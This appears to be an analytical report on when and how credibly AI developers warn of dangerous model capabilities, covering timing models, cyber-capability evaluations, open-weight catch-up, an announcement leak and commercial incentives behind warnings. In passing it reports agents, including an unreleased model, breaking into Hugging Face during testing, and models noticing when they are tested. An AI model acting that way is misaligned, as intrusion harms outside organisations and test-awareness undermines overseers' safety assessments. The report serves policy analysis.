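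They also list drawbacks of the buffer, which delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that same month that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society.

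### A simple model of timing

A warning that comes too late leaves no time to prepare, and one that comes too early is more likely to be wrong. A formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

V(L) = p(L)·B(L) − (1 − p(L))·C − H

V is the value of the warning, and p is the chance that its claim is right. L is the lead time, the number of months before attackers can use the capability, and B is the benefit of the preparation people can do in that time. C is the cost of a false alarm, such as money hospitals spend on a threat that never arrives. H is the harm from informing attackers and rivals.

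The benefit B grows with lead time, but more and more slowly, because sensible people do the most useful work first. The chance p shrinks as lead time grows, because nobody can predict far ahead in this field. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. A forecaster who trusted the November estimate would have expected these abilities too late, and one who extrapolates from the jump in April could expect later abilities too early.

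The numbers in this table are invented. They use arbitrary units, with C set at 30 and H at 10.

| Lead time L (months) | Chance the claim is right, p | Benefit of preparation, B | Value of warning, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 80 | 48 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 95 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 100 | −7.5 |

Six months ahead is the best of these times to issue a warning. A warning on the day itself is certainly true but only informs attackers, while a warning two years ahead is probably wrong. Doubling the lead from six months to twelve adds 15 units of possible benefit but cuts the chance of being right from 80 to 50 per cent, and that loss outweighs the value of the extra preparation.

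If p and B change smoothly, the best time to warn satisfies p(L)·B′(L) = −p′(L)·(B(L) + C), where primes mark rates of change. The left side is the extra preparation that a slightly earlier warning allows, multiplied by the chance that the claim is right. The right side is the expected loss from the earlier warning's lower reliability, since a fall in p reduces the expected benefit and increases the expected harm from a false alarm.

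The best time to warn depends heavily on how fast people can prepare. Suppose defenders are slower, so that six months of work is worth only 40 units and twelve months 90. A twelve-month warning then becomes the better choice, with a value of 20 compared with 16 for a six-month warning. Warnings about biological weapons should therefore generally come earlier than warnings about hacking, because a new vaccine takes longer to develop than a software patch.

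A developer can also be right to warn of something it considers unlikely. By the formula, a warning is worth giving whenever p is greater than (C + H)/(B + C). With the six-month figures from the table, that threshold is 40/110, or about 36 per cent, so a developer that waits until it is sure may wait too long. The threshold is higher if false alarms do more harm. The calculation assumes that the developer counts harm to other people, which a company with a product to launch may not do.

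Developers can warn more than once. OpenAI first gave a cautious notice about Astra, then a firmer one later. A cautious early statement does less harm if it proves wrong, as long as readers notice the caution.

### How much notice have developers given?

The next table counts the days from several warnings to the event that each one most directly concerned.

| Warning | Later event | Notice |
|---|---|---|
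| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Release of the full model, 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| OpenAI on biology, 18 June 2025 | First model treated as High in biology, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| OpenAI on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Start of the rollout, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

The model with the longest notice turned out to be the least dangerous. The recent notice periods are short even compared with the time ordinary software repairs take. Google's Project Zero normally allows a total of 120 days for vendors to write a fix and users to install it. Nearly seven months after the Mythos announcement, maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

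Ee and Kraprayoon explain why repairs are slow. Developers have to check that a patch does not break something else, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024, disrupting airports around the world. Administrators then have to test the patch again and find a time to install it without interrupting users. Flaws in hardware are worse, because the affected machines can stay in service for decades.

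In 27 days, a company can install existing patches, check its backups and remove old accounts, but it can't replace an ageing network. Even less is possible in biology. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing drugs that work against many viruses, but nobody could finish any of these in the 29 days after OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had given an earlier hint, though. Toner quotes the system card for its Deep Research tool, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this to mean that the adaptation buffer had already begun.

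These intervals understate the time available in one respect, because they end when the developer releases its own model. Astra and Fable 5 came with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went only to vetted users, so attackers did not gain the full capability when these models were released. The more important date is when somebody releases an equivalent model that anyone can run without safeguards.

Early notice also doesn't help people who don't believe it. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, many senior US officials had insisted that such a thing would never happen, so the announcement surprised them despite Anthropic's private briefings. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting.

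### Have open-weight models caught up?

The best estimate of the delay comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. AISI tested two of the strongest open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on the simulated company network, but AISI had fewer tests there and trusted the comparison less. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

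The institute described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Four months, the short end of the estimate, is about the same as Project Zero's 120 days, so a vendor could write a patch and users could install it only if nobody was late. Seven months would be easier for a well-run company, but not for a hospital with old equipment.

Adding 4 to 7 months to the Mythos announcement gives a date between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of calculation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps and open-weight developers might not repeat them on schedule. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, which is another reason to expect a longer wait.

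Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to release its weights in late July, still trailed the leading US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten tries, while the finished version of Mythos Preview had done so in six. On ExploitBench, it reached the top score for none of the 41 browser flaws, while the leading models did so for an average of 20.

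GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came much closer. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, but does not specify which version of Mythos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. This does not show that it had matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced four months earlier, in April, because the institute's charts compare Chinese models with a trend line and Mythos Preview was well above it.

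GLM-5.3 did less well in other tests. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore be much less useful against new programs.

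Open-weight models have done best at finding flaws. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the security company Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent at detecting one common kind of access flaw, against 37 per cent for the best Claude model Semgrep tested. Drew Dennison, the company's technology chief, said that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. In November, another security company, A Security, tested how well models could find and exploit flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws, more than any of five closed models, but A Security tested no Anthropic models.

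By early December 2026, one open-weight model had come close to Mythos on one measure of exploitation, according to Anthropic, but none of these tests showed an open-weight model matching the finished Mythos Preview at attacking a whole network. Defenders had almost no time to prepare for models that find simple flaws, but they have had at least eight months to prepare for models that can carry out a long attack. If a developer treats hacking as a single ability, its warning will come too late for one group of defenders or too early for another.

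The buffer can also end without a new model. Toner feared that somebody would discover a technique that suddenly made existing models better at hacking. Dennison's tests show that this concern is realistic, because his largest improvements came from adding software that directed a model to the right parts of a program, rather than from changing the model.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated network with much stronger defences in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models an easier start than intended. If open-weight models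 stay 4 to 7 months behind, counting from the start of Astra's rollout, they could do the same between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review their risk assessments.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner proposes that developers delay the wide release of a dangerous capability and that researchers get better at forecasting it. In the formula, better forecasts raise p at long lead times, which makes earlier warnings worthwhile. She doesn't claim these steps will always be enough. She thinks society's chances are poor if AI advances very fast and several dangers arrive together. She also has less confidence in adaptation against AI that escapes human control than against misuse by people.

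### Informing attackers and rivals

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "information hazard", distinguished between ways that true information can be dangerous. A virus's genetic sequence is dangerous because somebody could use it to build the virus. An idea alone can also be dangerous, and so can drawing attention to an idea that is already public. A capability warning seldom includes anything like a genetic sequence, but it nearly always draws attention to an idea.

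Aisle's work on Mythos shows how much a few published examples can reveal. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models Aisle tried, including a small and very cheap one, recognised one of the published flaws and suggested plausible ways to exploit it. Software makers had already patched the published flaws, but criminals could still have learned from the examples. Leaving out the details would have made the warning safer but less believable, because outsiders could use them to check Anthropic's claims.

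Rivals learn from a warning that the capability is possible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about the atomic bomb in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), arguing that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. After the Mythos announcement, the founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented his own system as "China's version of Mythos", according to SC Media.

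By July, four closed models on public sale had completed the simulated company attack, but this does not show that the warning caused their progress. Their developers very probably started before April. AI companies already knew that hacking scores were rising, and they would have learned about Mythos Preview from an ordinary product launch. The risk of alerting rivals is probably greater when a developer reveals an unexpected ability, or a new method of producing one, than when everybody is working towards the same goal.

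If a warning does the same harm H whenever it is given, H affects whether a developer should warn but not when. In the invented example, six months is the best lead time unless H exceeds 58, in which case silence is better than warning at any of the listed dates. In practice H may grow with the lead time, because attackers can also use the months to prepare. That favours warning the public later than the people who repair the software.

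### The Mythos leak

Anthropic did not fully control the timing of its warning. On 26 March 2026, twelve days before the announcement, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that a draft blog post about the model was in a publicly searchable data store of close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and the company blamed the exposure on human error.

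The draft already contained much of the April warning. It described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. It also set out the plan to give defenders early access. After Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic blocked searches of the store and confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers.

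The leak gave the public 75 days' notice of the June release instead of 63, but most people could do little with the extra time because the draft described the model in frightening terms without offering examples to check, advice to follow or a programme to join. Attackers also gained little, since the draft didn't explain any techniques. Rival developers and investors were best placed to use the news.

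A developer that plans to keep quiet until its defences are ready has to allow for an accident like this. An accident becomes more likely the longer the developer waits and the more people it tells. It can limit the damage by preparing practical advice for defenders before it starts drafting the announcement.

### Danger before release

Measuring how early a warning comes by the number of days before release makes sense only if the danger begins at release. OpenAI's agents, including an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, so a warning timed to that model's release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

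If a model could be dangerous during testing or training, the warning has to come before the first risky test, or even before training starts. Bernardi and colleagues note that developers can roughly predict a model's abilities that early, and that governments can require them to report how much computing power they use or to register large training runs. Such forecasts are less reliable than test results, so false alarms are more likely. But preparation is also quicker, because the developer can do most of it alone by isolating its test systems and watching them more closely. A false alarm then costs the company some money and delays it by a few weeks, so it is reasonable to act on a forecast that is too uncertain to justify alarming the public.

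## Can a company be believed about the dangers of its own product?

A developer can isolate its own test systems without convincing anyone else of its forecast, but a public warning works only if hospitals, software makers and governments believe it. The company giving the warning usually also sells the model, and its critics think the warnings are part of the sales pitch.

### "Scare, hype, release"

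Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, made this charge in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalled that two months earlier the company had called Mythos too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, and that its valuation had then risen sharply. Now, he wrote, it had "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He argued that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark had followed the same pattern of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years, starting with the announcement of GPT-2, which all three had worked on before they moved to Anthropic.

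The sequence did occur, but a developer that honestly holds back a dangerous model until it has safeguards will follow the same one. In the Mythos case, Anthropic also released something somewhat different from what it had withheld, since Fable 5 passes dangerous requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, when it raised $65 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But Mint reports that on 6 April, the day before the warning, the company announced annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Investors would have paid much more for a company growing that fast even without the warning, and nobody can say how much the warning added.

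### Rules that hurt competitors

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he argues that the company wants regulation to sideline its competitors, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Tests, reports and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a rule that a large company can easily afford to follow can ruin a start-up. Open-weight developers could not comply at all with a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Legislators are more likely to pass such rules when they are frightened.

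If Sacks is right, Anthropic would be asking for rules that burden others more than itself. The evidence is mixed. The mandatory tests Amodei has proposed would apply only above a set amount of computing power, so they would spare start-ups and bind Anthropic. Google and OpenAI could afford them as easily as Anthropic could. Developers of large open-weight models would probably suffer most. LeCun spent years at Meta, which published such models, so he too has had a commercial interest in this dispute.

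If Anthropic's warnings are a strategy, they have not helped it much. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about limits on military use, so it resulted from the company's principles rather than its capability warnings. The June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models for all customers, are more relevant, because a government that has heard a developer call its models dangerous may treat them as dangerous.

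### What the developers stood to gain in 2026

A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise it to investors, because a model that can break into a bank can presumably also do a lot of profitable programming. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced in June that it had filed a confidential draft for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Marcus told Daily Sabah that the two companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing".

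| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Announced annualised revenue of $30 billion |
| 7 April | Announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public |
| Late May | Raised $65 billion |
| 1 June | Filed a confidential draft for its share sale |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 |
| 12 September | Amodei called on the industry to slow down |
| 22 September | Released a new Opus model |
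| 26 October | Published its prospectus |
| 19 November | Began trading on the Nasdaq exchange |

These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic raised money and issued warnings so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to a deal.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total for Anthropic's IPO at more than $107 billion, including a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It was the biggest listing in history. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), their combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion.

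Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. This makes greed a less convincing motive. But people who believe their company should lead the field have another reason to want it to look powerful.

Anthropic also earns money from a reputation for caution. Kahn reports that its focus on safety has helped it win large companies as customers, because many of the measures that guard against catastrophe also make its models more reliable. He writes that Amodei's January essay is as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, though he does not think Amodei is insincere.

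### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to people who may buy its shares, contains some of the most alarming statements a business has ever made about its own product. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft that circulated in September devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the version Anthropic filed publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to them. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 pages to risks in its own prospectus.

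American law requires a risk section of this kind. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, quoted in Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, obliges a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A risk is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The section is therefore neither a sign of unusual candour nor a marketing stunt.

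Its length is harder to interpret. The SEC (2020) amended its rules to discourage companies from disclosing things that are not material, and Anthropic still wrote more than twice as much as SpaceX. But Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to include too much, because investors who lose money can sue over a danger that a company hid and will seldom sue over one that it exaggerated. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had described security problems as only a possibility when it had already found one.

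Readers disagree about what the prospectus emphasises. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that Anthropic suggested a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that AI could lead to new biological weapons and evolve beyond human control. One would expect this if the company were using both the power and the danger of AI as selling points.

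The blogger Zvi read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* likewise reports that Anthropic attributed the warning of catastrophe to researchers and policymakers. If talk of extinction helps sell shares, Anthropic made little use of it in the filing, which was its best chance to do so. But the calmer tone raises another doubt, because Anthropic gave investors a milder account of the danger than Amodei had given the public.

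A company also risks little with investors by admitting that its product could cause human extinction. Zvi observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of every other company's, so the risk gives investors no reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. Admitting to the risk of a smaller disaster gives them more reason to pay less, because a lawsuit or a ban could ruin Anthropic while its competitors carried on. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), saying that the more immediate question about "model misbehavior" was whether AI companies could still grow. Anthropic conceded that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it against a catastrophic accident, and that admission deserves more weight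 than a warning about extinction. Neither put investors off, and they paid $83 a share when the company had first asked for $70 to $78.

### Cheap talk

Economists have a theory of when to believe somebody who gains from being believed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses messages that are free to send, known as cheap talk, from a sender who knows something the receiver does not. Cheap talk can still be informative if the two want similar things, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver the address. The further their interests diverge, the less the receiver can learn.

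In the best-known example from Crawford and Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the receiver, who doesn't know it, to act as if it were higher by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the sender can credibly say only "low" or "high", and "high" covers everything from 0.3 upwards. If b is more than 0.25, the receiver learns nothing from the sender. So a company that slightly prefers to look dangerous could be believed about a broad category but not about a precise figure.

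Suppose there are only two cases. In the first, a company has a model that can break into banks. In the second, it has an ordinary model. Investors and customers will pay more if they think the model is powerful, and a warning costs nothing. The company will therefore issue a warning in both cases. A listener who thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of the first case should still think so afterwards:

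P(powerful | warning) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

If fear of exposure stops half the companies with ordinary models from bluffing, the last 1 in the formula becomes 0.5, and the answer rises to one in three. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since outsiders can often test a model later.

The answer never falls below 20 per cent, which sceptics sometimes overlook. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning useless as evidence, but it does not make the model harmless. Marcus ends his essay with a remark by the investor Charlie Munger, "show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome". A reader can predict from Anthropic's incentives that it will issue warnings, but not what its models can do.

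### When is withholding a costly signal?

Actions can be more informative than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can help an employer identify able applicants even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find the degree easier to get. Such an act is called a costly signal. It has to be harder or more expensive for bluffers, because otherwise they would do it too.

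Withholding a model can meet this condition. Suppose that a public release would earn $8 billion, and that a reputation for having a dangerously powerful model is worth $5 billion. If the model really is dangerous, releasing it would also cost the company $6 billion in lawsuits, bans and lost customers. By withholding it, the company gives up only $2 billion and gains a reputation worth $5 billion. A company with a harmless model would give up the whole $8 billion for the same reputation, so it would not bluff.

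The table shows what happens to the bluffer when circumstances change. All the figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Circumstances of a company with a harmless model | Public sales given up | Sales to chosen users | Net cost of withholding | Profit from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells no access and has enough computers | 8 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| Sells restricted access | 8 | 4 | 4 | +1 |
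| Has computers for only half the demand | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

In the last two rows a company with a harmless model would withhold it as well, and the signal fails.

Both circumstances applied to Mythos Preview to some extent. Mint points out that Glasswing participants would pay five times as much as for Opus once the free credits ran out. Computing power was also scarce. By May, according to a Fortune headline, Anthropic was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to cope with its growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that it might be unable to serve its customers adequately without enough computing power. Anthropic may have been unable to offer so expensive a model to everybody in April even if it had wanted to.

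The signal was therefore weaker than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests. It still had some value, because for two months Anthropic gave up whatever public sales it had the capacity to supply, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to anyone.

OpenAI sent a stronger signal in September, when it shelved a finished model that had done badly in safety tests. The Los Angeles Times adds that Sam Altman had indicated OpenAI would not go ahead with its stock market listing amid the growing safety risks. Both decisions were expensive, and Anthropic listed first. But OpenAI's losses were also deepening, and a company in that position may want to delay a listing regardless of safety.

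A company gives up much less by making a conditional promise. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reports that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. Both honest and cynical companies in a race would make such an offer, because neither would expect to have to keep it. Anthropic released its new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Wang and Soni quote the company's prospectus as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

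### Tests, rivals and awkward admissions

If outsiders can check a claim, they do not have to guess at the company's motives. The British tests of Mythos Preview, for example, independently supported Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws.

Mint saw further support in the companies that joined Project Glasswing, especially Google, which competes with Anthropic. But Google's participation is less convincing because it owns shares in Anthropic and bought more in the private sale. Zvi also quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing. Joining required little of the partners at first. Their decision to assign their own engineers to fix the problems the model found is better evidence, because few companies would do that just to flatter a supplier.

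Admissions that hurt a company are more believable than those that flatter it. A warning that a model can break into any network is alarming, but it is also a boast. Wang and Soni quote a less flattering admission from Anthropic, that models may notice when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors can only read this as bad news. If the law required Anthropic to disclose it, that is another reason to believe it.

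Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI safety might bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. According to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), it still expects to continue its political advocacy. The law required it to disclose these risks, but the advocacy is voluntary. A company that keeps speaking out despite such risks probably means some of what it says, though it may also think the commercial benefits outweigh them.

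### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from former employees, whom the companies no longer pay. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the post, which Axios published. He said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

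NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, which means he gave up at least some shares about ten weeks before they began trading. He had little to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His willingness to give up shares is credible evidence of what he believes, and fairly good evidence of what his colleagues had told him.

Two of those colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both men presumably benefit from Anthropic's success, but Hubinger's admission that it has no plan does little to promote the company.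 Their statements also made it harder for Anthropic to play down the danger. Before the prospectus appeared, the news site The State of AI pointed out that if the company played down the danger, a serving research leader would be on record contradicting it.

These statements make it hard to argue that the fear is only a sales technique, but they do less to show that it is justified. Axios said it would be reckless to ignore the researchers, but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job at a company founded to make it safe, and once there they talk mostly to each other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

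### Sincerity and accuracy

A warning can be sincere and wrong. Kahn gives an example from early 2025, when Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true of Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share a year later was about 20 to 40 per cent. Nothing suggests that Amodei was lying. He seems to have assumed that other companies would change as fast as his own, which is an easy mistake for someone who works among early adopters.

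Delo.ua's *CEO Anthropic розкрив ризики ШІ та підходи до безпечного використання моделей* reports Amodei's November 2025 reply to people who called Anthropic's approach "safety theatre". He said that outsiders could already check some of the company's claims, that others depended on the future, and that the company would not always be right.

A warning can be both self-interested and true. A locksmith who tells a householder that her front door is easy to open hopes to sell her a new lock, but if he then opens the door with a bent wire, his motive no longer matters. Anthropic had much to gain from announcing that Mythos Preview could write working exploits, and the British institute found that it could. A company might even issue a warning it doesn't believe, purely for publicity, and turn out to be right.

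Whether Anthropic's warnings are true often matters more than whether the company is sincere. A hospital deciding whether to patch its computers needs to know whether the model can break into them. Sincerity matters more when nobody can check the claim, as with forecasts, because people must then rely mostly on the company's honesty and its record. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the company with the model.

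### Judging a new warning

A reader who comes across a new warning can ask several questions about it.

- Would the company have said the same thing if it were false? "Our model is extraordinarily powerful" is useful to a developer either way. "Our model broke into three organisations and we did not notice" is useful only if it is true, and then mainly to other people.
- What has the company given up? Income from restricted access and a shortage of computers both reduce the cost of withholding a model. A delay that lets a competitor go first raises it.
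- Who else has tested the model, and who pays them? A partner that owns shares in the developer is a weaker witness than a government institute, and an institute that chose its own tests is better than one that received the developer's results.
- Does the company behave as though it believed the warning? Anthropic has said that in a sample week in July about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work, according to Wang and Soni. Some safety research needs people more than computers, so the figure is not conclusive, but a rise or fall over several years would be informative.
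- What would the company gain from the remedy it recommends? If it asks for a law, the reader should check whether the law would bind the company itself. If it advises everyone to install updates, it gains very little.
- Is the precaution worth taking even if the company is exaggerating? Banks had good reason to stop accepting voiceprints in 2024 whether or not they trusted OpenAI.

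## Do people stop listening when warnings are repeated?

A reader who has heard ten warnings about AI may not check the eleventh. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps raising false alarms about a wolf, and the villagers ignore him when a wolf does come. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect or the false-alarm effect, and have studied it mostly in warnings about electric shocks, icy roads and tornadoes. False alarms seem to make some people less responsive, but much less reliably than in the fable, and several studies found no effect.

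The boy was lying. An honest warner will also raise false alarms, and sometimes ought to raise a lot of them.

### How often should a careful warner be wrong?

Suppose that a needless alarm costs 1 unit and that failing to warn of a real danger costs 9. If the probability of the danger is p, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and silence has an expected cost of p × 9. Warning is the better choice when

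9p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.1.

So the warner should give a warning whenever the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. Of a hundred warnings given at 11 per cent, about 89 will be false, even though it was right to give all of them. The share of false alarms across a whole record depends on how probable the dangers are. If their probabilities were spread evenly between 10 and 100 per cent, 45 per cent of the warnings would be false. When dangers are rare, most cases lie near the bottom of that range, so the share is higher.

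American tornado forecasters accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer tornadoes. About three in four of their warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), and they warn of about seven in ten of the tornadoes that occur. Since 2012 they have tried harder to avoid false alarms. The share of false alarms has fallen, but they also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

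### Shocks and icy roads

In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) reported a long series of increasingly complicated laboratory experiments on people waiting for an electric shock. In one version, three successive warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as warning A began, so Breznitz designed a further experiment that put people under time pressure. He wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour, since a person who no longer fears a siren may still go to the basement out of habit.

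When an experimenter warns volunteers of a shock and then cancels it, the volunteers learn something about the experimenter, who controls the shock in a way that a forecaster can't control a tornado. An AI developer has partial control, because it decides whether to release its own model but not what its rivals build.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested false alarms in a simulation that posed no real danger. Participants managed a town's roads in winter. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spread salt, which cost $1,000 of a pretend budget, or to risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They could earn a few real dollars by managing the budget well. Most had a computerised aid that advised when to salt, and some of those also saw the probability of freezing.

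With these costs, salting pays whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20 per cent. The researchers made the aid more or less cautious than that, which changed how often its advice was a false alarm. The experiment is part of LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which gives results for 354 people. The table's last two columns show the average expected cost per night of their decisions, so lower figures are better.

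| Aid advised salt at a freezing chance of | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

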